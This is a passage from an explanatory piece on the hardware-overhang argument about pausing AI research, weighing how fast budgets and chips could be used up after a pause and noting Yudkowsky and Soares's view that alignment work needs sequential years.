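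That last point is about Altman, not the argument, but building more hardware does weaken the argument. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, another online post, separates the room for growth into budgets, hardware and software, and finds that a developer can only use up one kind by adding to another. Spending more now leaves less room for budgets to rise suddenly later, but it also leaves more chips for running automated researchers if they arrive.

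The LessWrong post discusses what the argument requires in practice. Suppose that safety researchers learn most from the strongest models, and that steady progress would give them two years with such models. They lose that time only if developers use up the overhang in much less than two years, perhaps in months. The 16 months of progress in the most favourable row of the table could come that fast, since it needs only better chips and the old budget, but a hundredfold increase in spending could not, because factories would have to make the chips first.

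Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the first supposition. They think nobody is close to knowing how to make an AI system want what its designers intend, and that this research takes years of sequential work, which bigger models do not shorten. They therefore think the extra time from a pause is worth having even if the hardware is ready to use when the pause ends.
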